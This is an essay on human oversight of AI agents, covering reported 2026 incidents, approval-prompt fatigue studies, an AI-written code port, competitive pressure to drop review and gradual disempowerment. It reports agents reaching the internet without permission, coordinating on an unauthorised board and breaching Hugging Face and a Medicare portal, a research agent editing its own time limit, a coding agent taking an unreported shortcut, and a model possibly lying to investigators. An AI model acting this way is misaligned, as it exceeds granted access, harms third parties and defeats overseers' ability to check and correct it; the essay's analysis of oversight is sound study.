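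American stock markets halted trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time, after falls of 7%. Each time, trading resumed and the day's loss stayed short of the next threshold, 13%, but prices kept falling until later that month. These episodes suggest that a pause is more useful when buyers have briefly disappeared than when people have good reason to sell, though they don't show what would have happened without the halts.

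### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents have caused harm over periods much longer than 15 seconds. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents worked together on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board to exchange about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

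The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it. OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI found out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

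People can react in well under two days if they know what is happening, and OpenAI had received warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), about a month before 27 June an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. Two weeks before the attack, they decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

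OpenAI says the leaders who handled a further incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. So some of its staff had noticed the activity, but the company had not recognised the danger. OpenAI was much like Wiener's factory owner, who could have stopped production on any day but did not know he needed to.

The volume of messages also made it harder to find out what had happened. If each of the 70,000 items contained 100 words, one person would need about 486 hours, or twelve working weeks, to read them once. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators called a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and were not confident that they would have caught it lying.

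OpenAI took even longer to notice an earlier incident in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, while researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the later dates from documents tabled in parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach by the Australian calendar. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 to tell the government. The agency's staff took almost 36 hours to see the email, and nine days passed before the agency informed the prime minister's office.

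The Australian authorities had not noticed the breach either. The country's investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A faster way of stopping the agent would not have helped, because nobody knew the breach was happening.

The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. No person intervened, so the harm was limited mainly by what the portal contained. The time to prevent a disclosure ends almost as soon as an agent reads the information. But the weakness in the portal stayed open to other attackers, so fixing it at any point in the 83 days would still have been useful. Recognising the breach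 promptly would also have given OpenAI another reason to tighten its controls before the attack on Hugging Face, which came 23 days after the breach.

### What trading has that other agent work lacks

In a financial market, everyone can see the price of each contract, and a computer can compare it with a threshold. Most agent work has no such number. Heavy messaging between agents may be a sign of trouble or of useful cooperation, and an agent collecting statistics may look normal until it reads one file that it shouldn't. At Knight, the size of the position was an obvious measure, but somebody still had to set up a stop based on it. Designers of other agent systems have to find a measure first, and it may not cover the failure that occurs.

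Trading in the E-Mini also takes place on a single exchange, which can halt everyone at once. A company can similarly halt the agents it runs, and OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation on 27 June. It could not halt Hugging Face's systems or the Australian portal, whose owners could only protect their own systems. When agents from many companies deal with one another across the internet, no single operator can pause them all. A partial pause may then remove participants on whom the others depend, as the separate pauses did in 2010.

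Exchanges can cancel some trades afterwards, which gives people hours to react, but Knight still had to bear the loss on its mistaken positions. Outside trading, a bank may be able to reverse a payment, and Hugging Face could cancel the stolen credentials, but nobody can take back private data once a stranger has seen it.

The analogy is too pessimistic in one way. Breaking into an organisation's systems took the agents hours or days, so people had time to intervene if they recognised the danger. For work like this, the useful improvement is better detection. An automatic halt can be slower than one on an exchange, as long as it responds to the right warning signs.

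According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI has promised to escalate alerts faster and to pause certain activity when staff cannot resolve an alert quickly. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in lost work and prevents $10 million of damage when an alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile if more than one alert in 200 is real, even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary. But the staff on duty on 27 June reached a decision, so a rule that covers only unresolved alerts might not have stopped the evaluation. Stopping it would also have required staff to understand what the agents were doing well enough to doubt that it was safe to continue.

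## What effective human oversight requires

Effective human oversight requires people who know enough, see enough and can intervene in time to change the outcome. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, but that ability alone did not make their oversight effective.

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's approval before acting, as when a manager signs each payment before it leaves. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can intervene, as when the manager sees the payments go out and can phone the bank. With oversight after the fact, a person reviews what the agent has done, as when the manager goes through the bank statement the next morning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between an "approver", whom the agent consults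 only in risky or pre-specified situations, and an "observer", who monitors an agent with full autonomy.

Requiring approval keeps an agent from acting before a person can intervene, but it also limits the agent to the speed at which the person answers. An agent that someone only watches keeps its speed, so the control delay has to be shorter than the reaction window. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent either. It can reverse some harm and stop a fault from recurring, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible mistake the first time it happens.

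### Four things an overseer needs

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They base this division partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents do ordinary research tasks.

Effective oversight requires knowing what an agent can do and how it tends to fail. People learn much of this by watching the agent work, and the faster it works, the smaller the share of its steps they can watch. Agents also revise their plans when they run into errors, so what a person knew at the start may be out of date a few minutes later. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit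 instead of making the experiments faster. A user who did not know it could do this would have relied on a limit the agent could change.

Observation means that people can see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its results. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

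Reviewing agents' logs can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost American cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which takes an adult about half an hour to read. Someone who delegated 16 questions like this could spend a whole working day reading the logs.

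Control means being able to direct the agent, for example by limiting which files it can open or by making it ask before it deletes anything. If a control makes the agent wait for a person, the wait takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent gets faster. A ten-minute wait for approval adds a sixth to a job that takes an hour, but it doubles the total time if the agent works six times as fast and needs only ten minutes. Users therefore have more reason to switch the control off.

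Timely intervention depends on the other three components because they determine how long the control delay lasts. People need observation to notice a problem, knowledge to decide what to do, and control to make a stop take effect. Passi and Singh find that companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation. A prompt is much easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Their fieldwork shows how oversight can fail but does not measure how often.

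### The queue for approval

If a firm runs 20 agents and each asks for approval six times an hour, its only reviewer receives 120 requests an hour. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each request can handle 30 an hour, a quarter of them.

If the agents do other work while they wait for answers, the backlog grows by 90 requests an hour. At the end of an eight-hour day, 720 requests are waiting, which is another 24 hours of work for the reviewer. If the agents stop until they get an answer, the backlog can never exceed 20, but each agent gets an answer only every 40 minutes and works for ten of those minutes. An agent that would otherwise be eight times as fast as a person is then only twice as fast.

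The firm could hire more reviewers. Four could handle the average number of requests but would fall behind whenever several arrived together, because they could never make up for time lost in quiet spells. If requests arrive at random, a fifth reviewer would cut the average wait to about a minute, and the firm would then employ one reviewer for every four agents. By comparison, some of OpenAI's researchers run sixteen or more agents each, alongside their other work.

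Without more reviewers, the firm can either leave three quarters of the requests unexamined or give each one 30 seconds. If the reviewer examines a random quarter of the requests and recognises four fifths of the harmful ones in that sample, the chance of catching any given harmful request is ¼ × ⅘, or one in five. Spending 30 seconds on every request is better only if the reviewer still recognises more than a fifth of the harmful ones.

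Random sampling works much better against a fault that recurs. If an agent makes the same kind of mistaken payment ten times, and the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. On average, four go through before the reviewer catches one. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but a reviewer who fails to recognise a fault once may well fail to recognise it again.

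*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which examines such failures for the Australian government, describes this problem as oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Saturated oversight can look normal from outside because the reviewer is still at the desk and still approving requests.

### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

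According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may review plans more carefully, or they may disagree with Claude Code's overall approach more often than with the individual commands it uses.

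Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer in the queue example would reach the fiftieth request after 100 minutes at 30 requests an hour, or after 25 minutes at 30 seconds per request.

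If that reviewer recognised 13.6% of the harmful actions they examined instead of 80%, examining a quarter of the requests would catch only about 3.4% of all harmful actions.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, a very small gain for interrupting someone at every step.

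Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people protecting their own systems might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and this usually makes people more careful. Low stakes alone also make the decline within sessions hard to explain, because the stakes were the same throughout.

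Many users had stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

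Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption isn't necessarily a safety check. In a sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures show that experienced users still pay attention, but not how many harmful actions they catch.

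Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view, and approval prompts show them the agent's proposed action first. Some experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it has passed its tests.

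### Half a million lines in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun, software that runs JavaScript programs, shows what happens when a principal gives up reading the work altogether. Bun was mostly written in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate it into another language, Rust, in eleven days in May. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to translate it.

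A careful reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or more than eight months of full-time work, to read the original code alone. The Rust version is longer, and the change added over a million lines, which would take the same reviewer more than 2,500 hours. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, as fast as 195 such reviewers could read.

Sumner relied on tests instead. Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, which each check that the program does a particular thing correctly. The tests were in neither Zig nor Rust, so they could check both versions. Other copies of Claude also reviewed the code. At least two examined each piece without seeing the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found that the new code released memory while another component was still using it. The Rust compiler,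 which rejects many errors of this kind, had accepted that code.

Sumner spent his own time guiding and reviewing the agents' work. He worked out the translation rules with Claude for about three hours, tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448, and spent much of the eleven days checking outputs for problems. When the agents began replacing functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. By 14 May the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. In July, Willison (2026) found that Claude Code was using the Rust version, which he believed was already running on millions of devices.

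The tests can only detect failures that somebody wrote a test for. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the same tests had missed the bugs that Sumner gives as his reason for leaving the Zig version. Kelley created Zig, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so neither is neutral. Kelley is right that passing the tests doesn't show the new code is free of bugs, but it does show that the new version behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, which is most of what a translation has to achieve. The Rust compiler also rules out many of the old memory errors, although it cannot check the parts of the code that developers mark as "unsafe".

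The port may be hard to maintain because, as the software blogger Liu (2026) points out, no human has fully read its 6,755 commits. An engineer might have to fix a strange fault that appears under heavy load six months later. Saying that nobody has ever understood the system probably overstates the problem, because the agents translated the code file by file and kept its structure, so engineers who knew the Zig version should recognise much of it. They would not have that help with a new program that an agent designed from scratch.

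*Rewriting Bun in Rust* reports that after the port, the team kept looking for faults with eleven rounds of AI security review and round-the-clock fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. These methods can find faults that ordinary tests miss, and they run at the agents' pace, but they do not give any person an understanding of the code.

### Losing the skill to oversee

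In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As an automatic system does more of a job, its operators lose practice and know less about what is going on. They still have to take over when the system fails, which is when the job needs the most skill.

Better agents make oversight harder because they give reviewers fewer errors to learn from. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who examines 30 an hour sees a harmful one about every 33 hours. If the rate falls to one in 10,000, the reviewer sees one about every eight weeks of full-time work. Total harm may still fall. At the higher rate, a reviewer who recognises four fifths of the harmful actions misses two in every 10,000 actions. At the lower rate, a reviewer who recognises none misses only one. The problem is therefore most serious for rare, severe failures, where one missed case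 can do more harm than all the small errors that the better agent avoids.

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes sustained attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the work. They argue that long use of AI systems weakens all three, so people who supervise agents gradually become worse at supervising them.

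Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. If a company counts approval as a sign that its agent did well, tired reviewers who approve whatever sounds confident will teach the agent to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers will find those plans even easier to approve without thinking.

Studies of automation find that people who rely on it lose skill and vigilance. Developers who supervise coding agents reportedly lose familiarity with the code and struggle to fix even simple faults. In one early study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced connectivity between brain regions. That study is weak evidence about oversight, because writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors.

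Anthropic's experiment found that people caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered. This decline occurred within single sessions, so a night's sleep might reverse it, and shorter shifts could reduce that kind of fatigue. A lasting loss of skill would be much harder to repair, but no study seems to have followed agents' supervisors long enough to measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a whole plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence of adaptation but doesn't show that these users catch more errors.

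Mitchell and colleagues see some value in clearer explanations and better logs, but they note that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. Reviewers also have limited time whatever interface they use, so organisations also have to arrange breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding people purely for output.

The last objection is that people will no longer need to oversee agents once agents reliably do what their principals want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that developers often train models on human ratings, which become less useful as raters become less attentive. This reply is convincing for present systems. But the arithmetic above suggests that an agent could become reliable enough for routine work long before it was perfect, and a principal might then reasonably accept weak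 oversight for that work.

### Supervising goals, samples and exceptions

Many people who use agents say that nobody needs to review each action, just as a company director does not read every email the staff send. Anthropic takes this view, arguing that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. A principal could approve the goal and the plan, check a sample of the work, and use software to flag the exceptional actions that need human attention.

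This makes the queue manageable. If each of the 20 agents submits one plan every two hours, the reviewer gets ten plans an hour and has six minutes for each. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take through its API appear irreversible. At that rate, a person would have to approve or reject about one of the firm's 120 actions an hour before it went ahead. The estimate is rough because Anthropic had Claude judge individual actions without seeing everything that customers did with the results.

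Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. The agent in the fruit fly test had an appropriate goal and gave an acceptable answer, but it skipped a step in between. Checking a sample of the work could reveal such shortcuts if the agent took them often and the person checking knew how the analysis should work.

The exceptions depend on what the software can recognise. Suppose one in 1,000 of the firm's actions is dangerous, or about five in a 40-hour week. A classifier that blocks 89% of them would let one through roughly every two weeks. A person who reviewed every action with the accuracy of Anthropic's testers would let through about four a week. The automatic check is far better for clearly dangerous commands.

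The firm also needs to know if the classifier is getting worse. A reviewer who examines a quarter of the actions the classifier allows, and recognises four fifths of the dangerous ones among them, would find a mistake about every nine or ten weeks. The firm can find out much sooner by planting dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to test human reviewers, and the same method would work for a classifier, though it can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

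*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes deciding in advance which tasks need a person. AI systems would have full autonomy for low-risk work such as data entry, would need supervision for tasks such as content moderation, and would only assist with high-risk ones such as surgery. This directs human attention to the cases where it matters most, but the type of task is an imperfect guide to risk. The OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, which few people would have classed as dangerous. Limiting what the agent could access would have addressed that risk better than classifying its task.

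Quick checks chosen by an expert can also help. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory had agents label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. He first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they did not, he knew something was wrong. But the graph would hardly change if the agent attached every label to the neighbouring frame, an easy mistake to make because some programming languages count from zero and others from one. He could watch for that error because he knew the data and the tools well.

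The case for supervising goals, samples and exceptions is strong when most mistakes are reversible, an independent check exists, and someone still understands the work. Bun's port met the first two conditions fairly well, since the team could test the new version against the old one before releasing it. OpenAI's staff did not understand the work well enough on 27 June.

Maintaining that understanding takes time and produces no immediate output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and a firm that follows this advice gives up some of the speed it gained by using AI. According to Anthropic, team and enterprise customers who use the automatic check instead of manual approval complete about 25% more pull requests. Those customers chose to adopt the check and may have been busier anyway, but a manager who sees that figure has an obvious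 reason to cut back on review.

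## Whether competition forces people to give up review

A manager who would rather keep careful review may still cut it because a rival has already done so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight would probably lose to companies that hand substantial control to AI systems. Competition will make even people who value review drop it if three premises are true, and the argument depends on all three: in some contests, whoever acts sooner wins; waiting for a person to review an agent's action takes long enough to lose those contests; and rivals who would all prefer to keep review can't check or enforce one another's promises to do so.

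### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth 10 units, and each decides whether a person reviews its agent's actions beforehand. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one drops review, that firm wins 90% of the time. Unreviewed mistakes cost the firm that makes them 2 units on average. The table gives the average payoffs, with the firm's own payoff before its rival's.

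| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Firm drops review | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each firm gains 2 by dropping review, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the contract is worth *V*, a firm that alone drops review wins with probability *q*, and unreviewed mistakes cost it *e*, then dropping review pays whenever

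*V* × (*q* − ½) > *e*

In the example, speed is worth 4 and mistakes cost 2. If mistakes cost 5, both firms keep review. They also keep it if the faster firm wins only 60% of the time, because speed is then worth 1. Fines, higher insurance premiums and lost customers add to *e*. But if outsiders bear most of the harm, a firm may drop review even when the total harm is greater than the firm's gain.

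Firms that compete repeatedly can also protect review if each keeps it until the other drops it. A firm that drops review first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. If its rival notices immediately, dropping review doesn't pay as long as each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. If noticing takes ten rounds, that chance has to be at least 93%. Faster agents can fit more rounds into the time people need to notice, which makes cooperation harder.

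### Intruders and defenders

Cyber security is the clearest case of a contest that speed can decide, and intruders will not agree to slow down. Criminals who break into a network usually start on one computer and then move to others that hold something valuable. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, calls the time this takes "breakout time" and reports that it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. The company says criminals were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that data theft began within four minutes in one intrusion. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and can measure only the intrusions it observes, so other networks may have different averages.

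An analyst who takes ten minutes to approve disconnecting a computer would stop the average intruder but not the fastest. Suppose disconnecting a laptop by mistake wastes $100 of an employee's time, while letting an intruder spread costs $1 million. If waiting for approval would let the intruder through, disconnecting immediately costs less on average when more than one alert in 10,000 is real. The analyst can check the alert afterwards and reconnect the laptop if it was false. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records by mistake could do far more harm, so the same reasoning may favour waiting for approval there. Fast intruders therefore give defenders a much stronger reason to automate inexpensive, reversible actions than to automate others.

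The attackers in one cyber espionage campaign kept human approval, although no regulator or customer required it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, at times making several requests a second. Anthropic inferred this share from the pace and pattern of activity on its own service, so outsiders cannot easily check it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics were sceptical.

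The group's operators decided when Claude could move from scouting a network to attacking it, whether it could use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Review and approval therefore took at most a seventh of the combined time, so dropping them would have saved little unless Claude often had to wait for an operator. Review also helped the attackers catch errors because, according to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

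Both of these reasons for keeping approval could disappear. A faster agent would make review a larger share of the total time, and a more reliable agent would leave the operator with fewer errors to catch.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked at the Pentagon, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that militaries have to go faster to keep up with one another. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so quickly that fighting escalates before people can control it. The name comes from flash crashes in financial markets.

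Suppose two countries let their armed drones return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor leads one drone to fire, and the other side's drones respond. If each exchange takes two seconds and doubles the number of drones involved, more than a thousand drones are fighting after 20 seconds, while officers on both sides are still reading the first alert. Neither government chose to fight, and every system except the sensor worked as designed.

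In an earlier article for Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers. No authority can stop both armies at once, and an army that pauses alone may be destroyed. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, also quotes him asking how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

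How plausible this is depends on the weapons. Cyber attacks and short-range weapons can reach their targets almost immediately, so the time people take to decide may settle the outcome. If a warship needs six hours to get within range, deciding in milliseconds instead of minutes gains very little.

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Rivals would find it hard to verify a promise to keep human approval of strikes, because the same drone could wait for approval or not, depending on its software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

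Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. An expert group agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether they would be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations then asked a UN-backed conference in Geneva to allow one year to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, also proposed starting negotiations.

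The conference ended on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the underlying convention, which 128 countries have ratified, works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on *The Guardian* and the Associated Press. Russia delayed the talks, and the United States did not support binding rules.

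This outcome fits the competitive argument, because leading developers of the weapons resisted limits on them. But a country can refuse a treaty and still require human approval for strikes. Activists cited by CNA say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. Armies also have reason to keep human approval, since a drone that chooses the wrong target may kill their own soldiers.

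### The promise about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China distrust each other, and neither can inspect the other's command system. Their willingness to make this statement suggests that speed and distrust are not enough to make countries abandon review.

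The game suggests why they could. If leaving the decision to a machine adds a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken launch, and a country loses 10,000 units from such a launch, the average loss is 10 units, which is more than the 4 that speed was worth to the two firms. Speed may also matter less than it seems, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive and submarines at sea could retaliate even after a successful attack. If neither country gains by removing human control, both can keep their promises without inspectors.

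A false alarm in 1983 shows what human judgement can contribute. A Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles. As Rodriguez recounts, protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report the launch to his superiors, but he correctly judged that the warning was false. An automated system could have made the same judgement only if its designers had anticipated a reason to doubt the sensors, and they might not have.

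The counterexample is limited, though, because the statement is not legally binding and covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that detect attacks or advise leaders. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might make the final decision without being able to check the warning. The promise was also easy to make if neither country wanted a machine to decide.

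### When minutes matter in business

In ordinary business, a ten-minute delay rarely determines which company wins. A company that spends four months building a product and a year selling it loses almost nothing if a manager takes ten minutes to check an important decision. Share trading is an exception, as was Microsoft's simulated market, where customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business replied first.

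Reviewers' wages are a more common source of pressure. In the earlier example, a firm with 20 agents needed five reviewers to handle 120 requests an hour without long waits. If each reviewer costs $50 an hour, review adds about $2.08 to the cost of each action, and a rival that drops review can charge about $2 less per action.

Whether the rival profits depends on its mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful ones. Review then pays for itself if a harmful action costs the firm more than about $2,600. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold rises to about $15,300. A firm with such ineffective review might reasonably drop it even without competitors, and spend the money on better automatic checks.

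Kulveit and colleagues give no data on companies that lost business because they kept human oversight. The software company that He and colleagues studied let nearly a third of its code changes through without human review, but it was trying to meet a target its own management had set. This is evidence that firms drop review to increase output, but it doesn't show that competitors forced this one to do so.

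The cost of a serious error is a strong reason to keep review. The $460 million that Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes would have paid 4,600 reviewers for a year at $50 an hour. A firm that drops review may win customers for several years before an error bankrupts it. Rivals that keep review benefit only if they survive that long, so competition can favour reckless firms when disasters are rare.

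Customers can require human approval in their contracts, as a hospital might for prescriptions, but this works only if they can tell whether anyone actually reviewed the work. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse deals, and careless review could be just as hard to notice.

An insurer can check whether a firm reviews its agents' actions more easily than a rival can, because it can demand access to the firm's records before agreeing to cover it. If the insurer adds $3 to the premium for each unreviewed action, a firm that drops review to save $2.08 per action loses money. To set such a premium, insurers need to know how likely failures are, and they may have little experience with new kinds of agents.

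Regulators can remove the disadvantage of keeping review by requiring it of every firm in a market. This works less well when competitors operate in countries with different rules. It also works poorly if firms can satisfy the rule by having an exhausted employee approve everything.

AI companies have also proposed restraint among themselves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to proceed at a pace safety work can match, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that such calls may become "performative restraint", because the companies would choose their own safeguards and control most of the information needed to check them. The essay acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and let outside organisations investigate, so some checking is possible. But the investigation began only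 after OpenAI discovered the problem, and OpenAI supplied much of the data.

### When institutions no longer need people

A company can stop reviewing its agents and still depend on human workers, customers and investors. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about what happens when that dependence ends. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

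If AI systems do this work more cheaply and quickly, each institution has a reason to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind their competitors. Governments would then depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and so can give taxpayers less influence. The process, which they call gradual disempowerment, doesn't require any AI system to seek power or disobey its instructions.

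Solving the problem in one institution can make it worse in another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they needed, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their work. In a mild version of this scenario, people remain wealthy but have little influence. In a severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

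In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out political conflict. Jedlička argues that it includes feedback that strengthens AI's influence but not feedback that could weaken it, such as organised opposition. Local campaigns against data centres are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but does not show that opposition would be strong enough to prevent it.

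Another objection is that people can give up decisions and still keep ownership. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that someone could let an AI system invest their money with no oversight and still own the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The essay therefore predicts that competition will concentrate power among a few people, unless the AI systems pursue goals of their own. It roughly estimates that everyone losing control to AI systems that reliably do what people want is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't.

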